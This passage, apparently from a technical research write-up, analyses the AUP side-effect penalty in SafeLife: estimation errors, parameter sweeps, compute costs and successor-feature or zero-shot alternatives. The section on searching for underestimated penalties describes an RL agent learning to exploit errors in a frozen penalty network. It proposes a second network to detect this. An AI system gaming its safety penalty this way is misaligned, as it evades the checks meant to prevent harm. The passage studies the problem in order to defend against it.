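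Training passes this excess back to earlier states. If the same excess arose at every step, it would accumulate to $0.97 \times 0.74/0.03$, or about 24, on a scale with a maximum of 33. With a correlation of 0.9 between the errors, it would still reach 7.6. These figures are illustrative, since actions are rarely all equally good, but *ADDQ* (2025) uses the same statistics of Gaussian maxima to derive a lower bound on overestimation in a simple case.

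Overestimation is also common in practice. Nagarajan, White and Machado found it in 56 of 57 Atari games when they tested Double DQN, an algorithm designed to reduce it. The algorithm still overestimated because its second estimator is a delayed copy of the first.

If the network overestimated both actions equally, the errors would cancel out in AUP. But the overestimates will differ if one action leads to open ground with many equally good moves and the other leads to a corner with only one. The network would overrate the open ground more, and AUP would penalize the difference as though it were a side effect. If the target instead used the action the auxiliary agent chose, this bias would not arise, but the network would estimate the value of an imperfect policy.

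### Boards that the auxiliary agent rarely saw

The frozen network must estimate values for boards that a different agent reaches while pursuing a different goal. For example, an auxiliary agent rewarded for crowded screens isn't rewarded for finishing a building task, so it may produce few examples of nearly finished levels. PPO also discards its experience after each round of updates, so the auxiliary agent's behavior late in training has the most influence on the final network.

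*ADDQ* distinguishes uncertainty caused by chance in the environment, which more data can't remove, from uncertainty caused by the learning process, including exploration and function approximation. Unfamiliar boards increase the second kind. Data from the penalized agent would reduce it, but the network is frozen before that agent produces any.

The auxiliary agent may have rarely tried some actions, even on boards it has often seen. Each update corrects only the output for the action the agent took, though the other outputs also change because they share hidden layers. The agent's entropy bonus is weak, so it has little reason to try actions that seem unhelpful, which often include waiting (the no-op). If it chose the no-op on 1% of its steps, the network would have 10,000 examples of waiting, spread over all the boards the agent visited.

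A poor estimate for the no-op is especially damaging because it affects the penalty for every other action. Suppose the estimate is 2 too high. A harmless move then has a measured gap of 2 instead of 0, and a destructive action that lowers the auxiliary value by 6 has a gap of 8 instead of 6. If the estimate is 2 too low, the harmless move still has a gap of 2, but the gap for the destructive action falls to 4. At $\lambda = 0.1$, either error gives every harmless move a penalty of 0.2.

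Researchers could measure these errors directly in SafeLife by copying a board, taking an action in one copy and a no-op in the other, and letting the auxiliary policy continue in both. Repeating this many times would give the true average difference for that policy, which they could compare with the network's estimate. If the errors were much larger on boards reached by the penalized agent than on boards reached by the auxiliary agent, unfamiliarity would be the likely cause. Turner and colleagues did not report such a test.

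### Effects too far away

In Turner's example of a robot that has a large effect on something a mile away, discounting can almost remove the effect from the penalty, even if the encoder represents the damaged object perfectly. The robot would have to travel to the object before the damage could affect its auxiliary reward. If it covers a metre per step, the journey takes about 1,600 steps. At $\gamma = 0.97$, discounting then reduces the difference in auxiliary value to less than $10^{-18}$ of its original size.

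Noise hides much closer effects. Even a difference of 33, the largest possible for rewards between 0 and 1, shrinks to about 0.22 if it lies 164 steps away, which is the same as the spread of the noise in the main example above. A network with that much noise could not reliably distinguish total destruction at that distance from no damage.

Averaging several networks would help only near this limit. Even a perfect Q-function would give a tiny gap for damage a mile away, because the true change in discounted auxiliary reward is tiny. A discount factor of 0.999 would preserve about a fifth of the difference over 1,600 steps, but the auxiliary agent would then have to learn values over a horizon of 1,000 steps, and its reward would have to make going to the damaged area worthwhile.

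The SafeLife experiments do not test for this problem, because the agent's window covers nearly the whole board. Turner and colleagues left distant effects to future work.

### Searching for underestimated penalties

The errors discussed so far are unrelated to what the penalized agent does. But PPO reinforces whatever earns the highest recorded reward, so it favours actions whose penalties are too low. This resembles the optimizer's curse, in which the estimate for the option that looks best is likely to be too optimistic. Nagarajan, White and Machado describe this curse as the source of overestimation in Q-learning.

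Suppose an agent can choose among eight equally destructive shortcuts, each with a true gap of 6. If the estimated differences have a spread of 0.224, the lowest of the eight measured gaps will average about 5.7, and the agent gains little by choosing it. If the shortcuts lead through unfamiliar boards and the spread is 3, the lowest gap will average about 2.1. The agent would then receive roughly a third of the correct penalty.

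A frozen network makes such errors easier to exploit because it repeats the same error each time the agent returns to the same board. The penalized agent has 3.9 million steps on a small set of levels to find them. PPO reinforces routes that earn more reward, even when the difference comes from an error.

A reviewer of Turner and colleagues' paper asked whether an agent might overfit to its single auxiliary reward and cause more side effects after longer training. They responded by extending training from 5 million to 15 million steps, with three seeds. The side effect score changed as follows:

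| Task | Change in side effects |
|---|---|
| Append-still-easy | −24% |
| Append-still | −53% |
| Prune-still-easy | −12% |
| Append-spawn | +17% |

They concluded that AUP does not overfit. The results for the three tasks without spawners support this, since the score should have risen if AUP had increasingly exploited errors. The increase in append-spawn fits the conclusion less well. In the submitted version of the paper, AUP caused 46% as many side effects as PPO on that task. An increase of 17% would bring this to 54% if PPO's score stayed the same, but they did not report how PPO changed over the same period.

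Random yellow cells make the auxiliary values harder to estimate, so an agent could plausibly find underestimated penalties in append-spawn. But with only three seeds and large variation between runs, the increase could also be due to chance.

The same reviewer asked whether the penalty could measure how well an agent avoids side effects. It would be unreliable for an agent trained to reduce it, because a lower penalty could mean either less damage or better exploitation of errors. Double Q-learning uses one estimate to choose an action and another to evaluate it, and a similar approach could help distinguish the two cases. Researchers could train a second auxiliary Q-network on separate data and keep it out of the penalty. If the second network consistently gave larger gaps for the agent's actions than the first did, the agent would probably have learned to exploit the first network's errors.

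## What the parameter sweeps show

Turner and colleagues also tested how much encoder-based AUP depends on four of its settings, on append-still-easy, their tuning task. They varied the final penalty weight (λ*) over 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5, and then the number of auxiliary rewards over 1, 2, 4 and 8, keeping every other setting at its default. They also combined latent dimensions (Z) of 1, 4, 16 and 64 with curricula of 8, 16 and 32 levels and an unlimited curriculum with a new level for each episode. For comparison, they trained PPO without a penalty on each of the four curriculum sizes.

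The sweeps cover 22 AUP settings and four PPO settings. Each setting has 15 runs, with five seeds on each of three curricula, for a total of 390 runs. Each result is an average over the last 100 episodes of a setting's 15 runs. The paper gives no measure of spread, so small differences between settings may be due to chance.

### The default setting

With the default settings, AUP had an average return (task reward per episode) of 30.9, or 98% of PPO's 31.4. Its side effect score was 2.19, or 52% of PPO's 4.25. Each disturbed green pattern adds about 4 points to the score, so PPO disturbed roughly one per episode and AUP roughly one every two episodes.

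In the main comparison, AUP's side effects on the same task were 27.8% of PPO's. The paper doesn't explain why this differs from the sweep. The main comparison included a fourth curriculum, but that probably isn't the whole explanation. For it to account for the difference, PPO would have had to score about 11 on the fourth curriculum while AUP caused no damage, assuming the other three curricula were the same and all four counted equally. The sweep also averaged the scores differently and may have used different levels. The safest conclusion is that AUP removed between half and three quarters of PPO's side effects on the task used for tuning.

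In the submitted version of the paper, Turner and colleagues claimed an even better result for the default setting, 117% of PPO's return with none of the side effects. That sweep scored only the last episode of each of three runs, so three episodes without side effects were enough for a perfect score. The published figure covers 1,500 episodes.

### Heavier penalties

| Final penalty weight | Return | Side effect score | Side effects per 10 points of return |
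|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty (PPO) | 31.4 | 4.25 | 1.35 |
| 0.1 (default) | 30.9 | 2.19 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 12.1 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.34 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.00 | – |

Turner and colleagues describe the agent as more conservative at λ* = 0.5 and report that it stops moving as λ* increases further. But raising λ* from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced return by 61% and side effects by 55%, so the agent caused slightly more side effects per unit of return.

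The averages may also combine two kinds of run. If six of the 15 runs at λ* = 0.5 behaved like the default agent and the other nine stood still, the average return would be 12.4 and the average side effect score 0.88, both close to the reported values. In that case, the heavier penalty would have made more agents stand still without making any of them more careful. The results of the individual runs would show whether this happened.

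The default was the lowest λ* in the published sweep, and the next value was five times as large. The sweep therefore doesn't show whether a weaker penalty would prevent as much damage, or at what penalty strength agents start to give up on the task.

A reviewer of Turner and colleagues' submission noticed that side effects seemed to increase with a stronger penalty and asked them to verify this. The published side effect scores fall steadily as λ* rises, so the earlier pattern was probably noise from scoring so few episodes.

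### More levels

The table gives the side effect score followed by the return:

| Levels | PPO | Z = 1 | Z = 4 | Z = 16 | Z = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.25 / 31.4 | 2.19 / 30.9 | 2.52 / 32.1 | 2.91 / 35.4 | 2.49 / 25.6 |
| 16 | 4.45 / 31.6 | 2.89 / 25.3 | 3.41 / 30.7 | 4.25 / 28.1 | 3.95 / 27.9 |
| 32 | 4.12 / 33.5 | 3.01 / 25.5 | 3.39 / 27.7 | 3.93 / 29.3 | 4.05 / 26.9 |
| Unlimited | 5.04 / 32.1 | 3.93 / 26.1 | 4.22 / 30.7 | 3.95 / 32.0 | 4.16 / 29.5 |

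All 16 AUP settings had fewer side effects than PPO on the same number of levels, which Turner and colleagues call a robust advantage. The smallest margin is only 0.07, but if the penalty had no effect, PPO would have the worst of the five scores in all four rows only about once in 625 sweeps. However, AUP earned less reward than PPO in 14 of the 16 settings, so some AUP agents may have caused less damage by doing less.

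AUP's advantage over PPO shrinks as the number of levels grows. With Z = 1, AUP had 52% of PPO's side effects on eight levels, 65% on 16, 73% on 32 and 78% on unlimited levels. Its return also fell, from 98% of PPO's to 81% with unlimited levels, where it had nearly as many side effects per point of return as PPO.

The result for Z = 16 on unlimited levels is more encouraging, because those agents also caused 22% fewer side effects than PPO but earned practically the same return. Every episode used a new level, so this is the paper's best evidence that the penalty can work on unfamiliar levels. It is also the best of four results, so it probably overstates the benefit somewhat. With Z = 4, side effects fell by 16% and return by 4%, while with Z = 64 they fell by 17% and 8%.

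The submitted version of Turner and colleagues' paper attributed the decline to PPO's difficulty in generalizing to new levels. A reviewer was not convinced, because PPO's own results had not worsened much. The published version instead suggests that a single latent variable may be unable to encode many levels, which would make the auxiliary reward noisier and harder to learn.

If this were the main problem, a larger Z should help most when there are many levels. The results only partly fit this prediction. Raising Z from 1 to 16 increased return by 5.9 points on unlimited levels without increasing side effects. But it also increased return by 4.5 points on eight levels, and on 16 levels it increased side effects by almost half.

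Another possible cause is that the auxiliary agent gets less practice on each level. It trains for a million steps, which is 125,000 per level with eight levels and about 31,000 with 32. With unlimited levels, it plays each one for at most about 1,000 steps. The Q-network could therefore be less accurate for any particular board, even if the encoder were perfect. Training the auxiliary agent four times as long on 32 levels would test this.

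### Larger codes

A single latent variable (Z = 1) gave the lowest side effect score at all four curriculum sizes. Averaged over those sizes, the score was 3.0 for Z = 1, 3.4 for Z = 4, 3.8 for Z = 16 and 3.7 for Z = 64, compared with 4.5 for PPO.

Turner and colleagues suggest that auxiliary rewards based on more latent variables are harder to learn, and presumably leave the agent with a poor Q-function. Their evidence is how much auxiliary reward the agent collected over its million steps of training. A reviewer of the paper objected that this difficulty makes it impossible to separate the effect of a larger Z from the effect of approximation errors. The sweep therefore can't show whether a more detailed code would protect the board better if the agent could learn its value accurately.

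The curves don't measure the errors directly, either. The scale of the auxiliary reward varies between runs, so Turner and colleagues advise comparing only the slopes, but the slopes also depend on the scale. A flat curve might mean that the agent failed to learn, that it had little influence over the reward, or that its initial policy was already nearly optimal. A rising curve shows that the policy is improving, but not that the estimated differences in value between actions are accurate, which the penalty requires.

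Larger codes could also make the penalty worse for a reason unrelated to learning. A weighted sum of 64 latent variables may change with many features of the screen, including the agent's position. The penalty for breaking a pattern would then be harder to distinguish from the penalty for walking.

Researchers could separate these explanations by rescaling the auxiliary rewards to have the same spread for every Z, then training the Q-networks until they all predicted simulated returns equally well. They would also have to tune λ* separately for each Z, because the original tuning may have favoured the default. If Z = 64 still led to more side effects, the code itself would be the cause.

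### More auxiliary rewards

A reviewer of Turner and colleagues' submission asked what would happen with several auxiliary rewards, and the published sweep includes the answer:

| Auxiliary rewards | Return | Side effect score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (default) | 30.9 | 2.19 |
| 2 | 29.6 | 2.42 |
| 4 | 9.6 | 3.77 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 1.27 |

The results surprised Turner and colleagues because adding rewards in the gridworlds had reduced side effects without harming task performance. They offered no explanation but hoped that better ways of interpreting the auxiliary Q-functions would lead to one.

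The extra rewards probably added almost no variety. This part of the sweep kept the default of Z = 1, and the paper describes only one encoder per run. Every auxiliary reward is then the same encoder output $E$ at a different positive scale $w_i$, and the penalty becomes

$$\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\left|Q_E(s,a)-Q_E(s,\varnothing)\right| = \lambda\,\bar{w}\,\left|Q_E(s,a)-Q_E(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

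where $\bar{w}$ is the average weight. With exact Q-functions, eight rewards therefore produce the same penalty as one, apart from its overall size. If the program used no weights when Z = 1, even the size is the same. The gridworld rewards were independent of each other, so each new one could protect something different. Turner and colleagues do not discuss this redundancy, but it follows from the settings they describe.

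Redundancy explains why two rewards did no better than one, but not why return collapsed with four and eight. All the weights are below 1, so they cannot make the penalty larger than the encoder's unweighted output would.

A penalty that was too heavy for some other reason would not fit the results well either. For example, if the program had summed the penalties instead of averaging them, four rewards would have acted roughly like λ* = 0.4. But agents with four rewards had nearly four times the side effect score of agents with λ* = 0.5, and a slightly lower return. Noise in the Q-networks is also an incomplete explanation, because averaging more rewards makes the false penalties more consistent but not larger.

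A shortage of training steps could explain these numbers. Each auxiliary reward needs its own million steps. If every run had a fixed total of five million steps, as in the main comparison on this task, that would leave 3.9 million for penalized training with one reward, 2.9 million with two, 0.9 million with four and none with eight.

In the main comparison, the AUP agent needed about 1.4 million steps of penalized training to match PPO's reward. After 0.9 million steps, it might well earn little and still cause a lot of damage, as the agents with four rewards did. An agent that never trained on the task would earn almost nothing, like the agents with eight rewards. However, the paper says that penalized training lasted 3.9 million steps throughout the sweep. If that is correct, insufficient training was not the cause, and the collapse remains unexplained.

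### Why one reward was enough

Turner and colleagues suspect that optimal values are heavily correlated across reward functions. Destroying a pattern would then reduce the agent's ability to achieve many different goals, so measuring its ability to achieve any one of them would usually reveal the loss.

The submitted version supported part of this argument with a theorem. Suppose that auxiliary rewards come from some probability distribution, and let $\Delta_R$ be the change in the optimal value of reward $R$ when the agent acts instead of waiting. Then

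$$\mathbb{E}_R\left[\,|\Delta_R|\,\right] \ge \left|\,\mathbb{E}_R[\Delta_R]\,\right|$$

because positive and negative changes can cancel on the right but not on the left. Turner and colleagues call the average optimal value "power", so an action that greatly changes the agent's power must have a large average penalty. But this doesn't guarantee a large penalty for a single reward. If an action changes four equally likely values by −8, −5, 0 and +1, the average change is −3 and the average penalty before weighting is 3.5. An agent that happened to draw the third reward would have no penalty at all.

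A reviewer of Turner and colleagues' submission found this step from many rewards to one unconvincing because it mixes up variation between auxiliary rewards with variation between the actions that reduce power.

The hypothesis has clear exceptions, such as pairs of rewards with opposite signs and the task reward, which failed to discourage side effects when used as the auxiliary reward. Optimal values might still be correlated for most rewards an encoder is likely to produce.

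Strong correlation would make extra rewards nearly useless, but not harmful. If the gaps for different rewards had a correlation of 0.9, averaging eight of them would reduce the variation due to the choice of rewards by less than 5%. The hypothesis therefore doesn't explain the collapse. The sweep also doesn't test it, because all the rewards in a run were essentially the same.

One reward may also have been enough because the encoder's output varies smoothly with the whole screen. The optimal value of a random gridworld reward depends mostly on a few high-reward states, so a side effect matters only if it changes access to them. With the encoder, a lasting change to the board can shift the reward a little at every later step, even if the agent can still reach the best screens.

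### Separating the explanations

The easiest test would be to train one auxiliary Q-network, copy it three times and average the four penalties, which is mathematically identical to using one network. If return still collapsed, the cause would have to be a programming error or a difference in the training schedule.

Researchers could then train four networks separately on the same encoder output and give every agent the full 3.9 million steps of penalized training. Any remaining loss of performance would come from errors in the networks. They could also replace the single encoder with four separately trained ones to test whether variety helps. If side effects fell, that would show that one reward was not enough.

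Researchers can test the correlation hypothesis without training more penalized agents. They could take Q-networks based on different encoders, calculate each network's gaps for the same actions on the same boards, and measure how closely the gaps agree. Doing this separately for ordinary moves and for actions that destroy green patterns would also answer the reviewer's objection. The hypothesis requires nearly every network to produce a large gap for the destructive actions, even if the networks differ in which moves they score as harmless.

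## What the auxiliary training costs, and how it could cost less

Turner and colleagues reported the computing time for every condition in their comparison, on a mixture of two models of graphics card:

| Condition | GPU-hours per run | Compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 6 | – |
| L1 penalty | 6 | the same |
| Projection-based AUP | 7.5 | +25% |
| Encoder-based AUP | 8 | +33% |
| DQN | 16 | +167% |

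The AUP agents took two hours longer to train than the PPO agents, although both trained for the same total number of steps. Turner and colleagues attribute the extra time to preprocessing. To calculate the auxiliary reward, the program has to render a game screen and shrink it.

The autoencoder probably accounts for only about half an hour, because projection-based AUP has no autoencoder and still took 1.5 hours longer than PPO. PPO needed about 4.3 milliseconds per step. If all of those 1.5 hours went into processing screens during the million steps of auxiliary training, each of these steps took another 5.4 milliseconds, for a total of more than twice PPO's time per step. Some of the time may instead have gone into running the frozen Q-network while the penalized agent trained.

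### Steps in the environment

Outside a simulator, the number of steps can matter more than GPU-hours, because a robot needs real time for every movement. Encoder-based AUP uses 1.1 million of its five million steps (22%) before the agent starts learning the task.

Turner and colleagues call this overhead minimal. They argue that once AUP started training on the task, it needed fewer steps than PPO to learn it, and so reached PPO's final return at the same time as PPO in append-still-easy and append-spawn. In their more detailed account of append-still-easy, though, PPO converged after 2 million steps and AUP matched it after 2.5 million. In append-still, AUP remained behind PPO after 6 million steps.

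The overhead grows quickly with the number of auxiliary rewards, since each one needs its own million steps. If the penalized agent always gets 3.9 million steps, the totals are:

| Auxiliary rewards | Preparation steps | Total steps | Share spent on preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million | 5 million | 22% |
| 2 | 2.1 million | 6 million | 35% |
| 4 | 4.1 million | 8 million | 51% |
| 8 | 8.1 million | 12 million | 68% |

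With eight rewards, auxiliary training takes about twice as many steps as penalized training. If every extra reward also added 1.5 hours of processing, a run would take about 27 GPU-hours. The 2019 tabular agent didn't have this problem because each move updated the tables for all the auxiliary rewards.

Designers can avoid some of this training by reusing a trained Q-network. Trying four values of the penalty weight on the same levels would take 20 million steps if each agent trained its own network, but 16.7 million if all four shared one.

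Comparing the encoder's outputs for the next screens, without a Q-network, would take even less compute. A reader of Turner and colleagues' post suggested this but doubted that it would work in SafeLife, where chaos unfolds over time and the next screen may show little of the eventual damage. The comparison would also require a simulator or a predictive model to show what would have followed a no-op.

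### Learning from the same experience

The auxiliary agent and the penalized agent train separately because PPO is on-policy, meaning it needs data from its current policy. Off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning usually store past steps in a replay buffer. *Parallel Q-Learning* (2023) points out that this stored data does not have to come from the latest policy.

Turner and colleagues suggested that off-policy learning could train the auxiliary Q-functions and the penalized agent at the same time. At each step, the program would store the state, the action, the next state, the task reward and the encoder's output. The auxiliary networks would learn from the encoder's output, and the agent would learn from the task reward minus the current penalty. Training with eight auxiliary rewards would then take no more steps than training with one.

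Researchers had already combined tasks in this way for another purpose. *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (2016) describes an agent that learns to maximize several invented rewards alongside its main task, including one for changing the pixels on its screen. Off-policy learning lets it do this from a single stream of experience. In *Many-Goals Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the main policy chooses every action while a second part of the network learns Q-values for many goals from a buffer of the agent's best episodes.

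In both cases the auxiliary values only had to help the agent learn its main task by improving how the network represents the state, and inaccurate Q-values could still do that. AUP puts the Q-values into the reward, so their errors become false penalties.

Shared training would reduce the error that comes from unfamiliar boards, because the Q-networks would learn from the boards that the penalized agent reaches. But as the agent learned to avoid destructive actions, the new data would contain fewer examples of them. The estimates for these actions could then drift until they understated the actions' impact, and the agent might try them again.

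Each network's training would also be non-stationary, because updating the Q-networks changes the penalty and updating the agent changes the data. *Continual Auxiliary Task Learning* (2022), on learning many value functions in parallel, lists among the difficulties several sources of such non-stationarity and the high variance of off-policy updates. Its agent chooses actions specifically to improve the auxiliary predictions, which an agent with a task to complete can't always do.

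Off-policy learning might not save computing time either. With one auxiliary reward, the program now processes screens for 1.1 million steps. Processing a screen for every step after the random phase would take about 7 hours, at 1.5 hours per million. The program could avoid most of this time by training the auxiliary networks on a sample of the steps. DQN, which is off-policy, also took 16 GPU-hours without any penalty, so replacing PPO could add more computing time than the separate training phase did. Off-policy learning has the clearest benefit when each step takes a lot of time or money, or when there are many auxiliary rewards.

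### Learning the difference from the no-op

The penalty uses only the difference between two Q-values. Turner and colleagues therefore proposed learning that difference directly, as an advantage function relative to inaction:

$$D(s,a) = Q(s,a) - Q(s,\varnothing)$$

In the earlier example of building on a blue square, the Q-values were 14.6 and 14.2. A 1% error in either value changes the gap of 0.4 by more than a third. If a network output the gap directly, a 1% error would change it by only 0.004.

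The difficulty is finding a target to train it on. The current auxiliary reward is the same for both actions and cancels out, which leaves

$$D(s,a) = \gamma\left(\mathbb{E}\left[V(s'_a)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[V(s'_\varnothing)\right]\right)$$

where $s'_a$ is the state after action $a$, $s'_\varnothing$ is the state after the no-op, and $V$ is the optimal auxiliary value. The right side compares two different boards, while $D$ compares two actions on the same board. Knowing $D$ everywhere in the next states is therefore not enough to update $D$ in this one. The agent also needs their values.

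One solution is a network with one part for $Q(s,\varnothing)$ and another for $D(s,a)$, with $D(s,\varnothing)$ fixed at zero. Their sum is an ordinary Q-value, so the network can be trained on the usual target, while the penalty uses only $D(s,a)$. But at each step the agent sees the result of the action it took and not what the no-op would have done in the same state, so noise in the full values still affects training.

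In a simulator, the program could copy the board, apply the action to one copy and the no-op to the other, and use the same random numbers in both. In append-spawn, many of the yellow cells would then appear in both copies and cancel out. Each example would take twice as many simulated steps, but training might need far fewer examples. Turner and colleagues left the advantage function to future work and did not test any version of it.

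### One network for every linear reward

When the encoder has several latent variables, each auxiliary reward is a weighted sum of them, $R_w(s) = w \cdot E(s)$. This makes it possible to learn the values of all such rewards together, provided that they are values of the same fixed policy. For a policy $\pi$, define the vector

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t E(s_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

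Its first entry is the expected discounted total of the first latent variable, its second entry is the total of the second, and so on. The weights $w$ don't change over time, so they can move outside the sum and the expectation:

$$Q^\pi_w(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, w \cdot E(s_t)\right] = w \cdot \psi^\pi(s,a)$$

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, named this vector the successor features of the policy. It satisfies a Bellman equation,

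$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = E(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\psi^\pi(s',a')\right]$$

so a network can learn it in the same way as a Q-function, with the latent variables in place of the reward. For 16 latent variables and nine actions, the network needs 144 outputs instead of nine. After training, the value of any weighted sum takes only a multiplication and an addition for each latent variable.

Suppose that $Z = 2$ and that destroying a pattern, compared with the no-op, changes the successor features by $(-6, 2)$. Three different auxiliary rewards then give these gaps without any further training:

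| Weights | Calculation | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.9) | −1.2 + 1.8 | 0.6 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | −3.0 + 1.0 | 2.0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | −5.4 + 0.2 | 5.2 |

A designer could average over thousands of random weight vectors in this way, or instead use the largest gap that any weight vector of length 1 could produce. That gap equals the length of the change itself, which is $\sqrt{36+4} \approx 6.3$ here. A penalty based on this length would never miss a change because of an unlucky draw. With the default of $Z = 1$, however, the successor-feature vector has a single entry and is just an ordinary Q-function, so using successor features would not reduce the training.

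### Why optimal values need more

AUP is supposed to measure attainable value, and the best policy depends on the reward. Suppose an agent stands in a corridor between two rooms. The first latent variable is 1 in the left room, the second is 1 in the right room, and both are otherwise 0. If the reward is for either one of the rooms, entering that room on the next step and staying there has a value of $0.97/0.03 = 32.3$ at $\gamma = 0.97$.

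If optimal values were linear in the weights, a reward for both rooms, with weights of $(1, 1)$, would be worth 64.7. But the agent can't be in two rooms at once, so the optimal value is still 32.3. In general,

$$Q^*_w(s,a) = \max_\pi\; w \cdot \psi^\pi(s,a)$$

Each policy's value is linear in $w$, but the policy with the highest value changes as the weights change, so a single vector can't represent the maximum value.

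Successor features learned for a fixed policy can miss side effects, because they reflect only the options that policy would use. If the policy always goes left, for example, its successor features don't change when the agent permanently locks the right room. The penalty for locking it is then zero for every choice of weights, even though the agent can no longer collect the reward in that room.

Barreto and colleagues address this by learning the successor features of several policies and using the highest value that any of them gives, a method they call generalized policy improvement. With one policy for each room, the program would detect the locked door. They proved that an agent that chooses actions this way does at least as well as every policy in the set, apart from a loss of at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the estimated values.

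This guarantee would be of little use in SafeLife. At $\gamma = 0.97$, the possible loss is 67 times the error, so an error of 0.5 allows a loss of 33, which is the whole range of possible values when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The theorem also limits only the loss in the agent's performance, while AUP needs accurate differences between values. Barreto and colleagues tested the method on a sequence of navigation tasks and a simulated robot arm, where it made learning new tasks considerably faster.

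### Zero-shot reinforcement learning

Later methods avoid a separate search over policies. They belong to zero-shot reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains without knowing its eventual reward and, once given that reward, must act well without further training or planning. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) organizes the field by how each method represents values.

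With universal successor features, the network takes the reward weights $w$ as an input. During training, it learns from many randomly drawn weight vectors, and for each one it learns the successor features of the best policy for those weights. The optimal value is then approximately $\psi(s,a,w) \cdot w$. In the corridor example, the network could output $(32.3, 0)$ for a reward in the left room and $(0, 32.3)$ for one in the right room.

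The encoder from AUP could supply the features. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) lists autoencoders among the usual sources. But Di Ventura and colleagues warn that features learned for a separate objective may be unsuited to predicting successor features, so errors from the two stages can compound. For example, if the autoencoder does not encode green cells, the successor features built on it would lack that information.

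A forward-backward representation learns the features and their long-run totals together, as *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. One network, $B(s)$, turns each state into a vector. Another, $F(s,a,z)$, is trained so that its product with $B(s^+)$ predicts how much discounted time the agent will spend in state $s^+$ if it follows policy $z$. For a new reward $r$, the program averages $r(s)B(s)$ over stored states to get a vector $z_r$, and the optimal Q-function is approximately

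$$Q^*_r(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z_r) \cdot z_r$$

In theory, this works for any bounded reward, not just weighted sums of chosen features. Adding an eighth auxiliary reward in AUP would require computing one average over stored screens instead of training for another million steps.

The initial training is harder than learning one Q-function because it has to cover a family of rewards, and it needs varied data. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the assumption of good exploration among the challenges of these methods, and AUP's 100,000 random steps probably don't meet it. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that training on a fixed dataset can cause errors for actions outside the data. In AUP, rarely tried actions might include the most destructive ones.

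Di Ventura and colleagues compared several of these methods in a small gridworld called Four Rooms. The methods had similar total error and differed mainly in where the error came from. For example, successor features with a limited set of policies lose accuracy because the set may not include the best policy. Universal successor features remove that error but make the network harder to train.

As of October 2026, no published impact penalty appears to use successor features or zero-shot reinforcement learning. Existing zero-shot results don't show how well such a penalty would work, because researchers judge these methods by the return of the resulting policy. A policy can be nearly optimal even if the estimated differences in value between actions are badly wrong. A first test that takes little compute would be to check whether a forward-backward representation and an existing AUP agent's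 Q-network give similar differences for the same encoder reward.

Such a penalty would also allow a fairer test of whether using several auxiliary rewards helps. In the 2020 parameter sweep, all the rewards in a run were probably multiples of one encoder output. Zero-shot methods could provide dozens of different rewards with little extra computation.

### Giving the network its goal as an input

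A universal value function approximator (UVFA) is a more direct design from 2015. It takes the current state and a goal as inputs and outputs the value of pursuing that goal. A network trained on many goal squares in a maze can estimate the value of heading for a square it was not trained on.

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) used a UVFA to discourage side effects. They gave the agent an auxiliary reward for remaining able to complete possible future tasks. Each future task is to reach a particular goal state, and every state is equally likely to be the goal. If the shortest route to a goal takes $N$ steps, the task is worth $\gamma^N$. Breaking a vase makes every goal with an intact vase unreachable, so those tasks become worth nothing.

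This reward alone would encourage the agent to interfere with events that reduce its future options. It might take food away from a person, for example, because no future task could involve the food once the person ate it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore added a baseline, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the start of the episode. A future task counts only if it is also achievable from the baseline state. In a deterministic environment, if the agent needs $n$ steps to complete a task and would have needed $n'$ from the baseline, the task is worth $\gamma^{\max(n,n')}$, so the agent can't gain by making a task easier than it is from the baseline.

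Their UVFA was very small. One network processed the starting state and another the goal, each with a hidden layer of 30 units and an output of five numbers. The program took the dot product of the two outputs and passed it through a sigmoid to keep the value between 0 and 1. It stored 100 states the agent had encountered. After every move, it updated the values for 10 goals drawn at random from that set, so each move trained the UVFA on 10 tasks. The future-task reward also used a sample of 10 tasks instead of all of them.

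They compared the UVFA with an exact implementation in five gridworlds. In Sushi, the agent can interfere by taking a dish off a conveyor belt before a person eats it. In Vase, the shortest path breaks a vase, and in Box, it pushes a box into a corner. The two Soko-coin levels have two or three boxes that the agent can get stuck while collecting coins. The table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per episode at the end of training:

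| Level | No auxiliary reward | Exact, no baseline | UVFA, no baseline | Exact, with baseline | UVFA, with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0 | 1 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Vase | 1 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Box | 1 | 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Soko-coin-2 | 2 | 0 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Soko-coin-3 | 3 | out of memory | 1.04 | out of memory | 1.04 |

The exact version with a baseline avoided every side effect wherever it could run. The UVFA version prevented 88% of them in Vase, 78% in Box, 73% in Soko-coin-2 and 65% in Soko-coin-3. Approximation also weakened the harmful incentive to interfere in Sushi. Without a baseline, the UVFA agent interfered in about two thirds of episodes and the exact agent in all of them.

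The network may not cause the whole difference. The exact agents used a discount factor of 0.99 and the UVFA agents 0.95. In Soko-coin-2, the exact agents trained for a million episodes and the UVFA agents for 100,000. Krakovna and colleagues also chose the strength of the auxiliary reward differently, requiring the exact agents to earn the full task reward and the UVFA agents only 90% of it. Training both versions with the same settings would show how much of the difference comes from the approximation.

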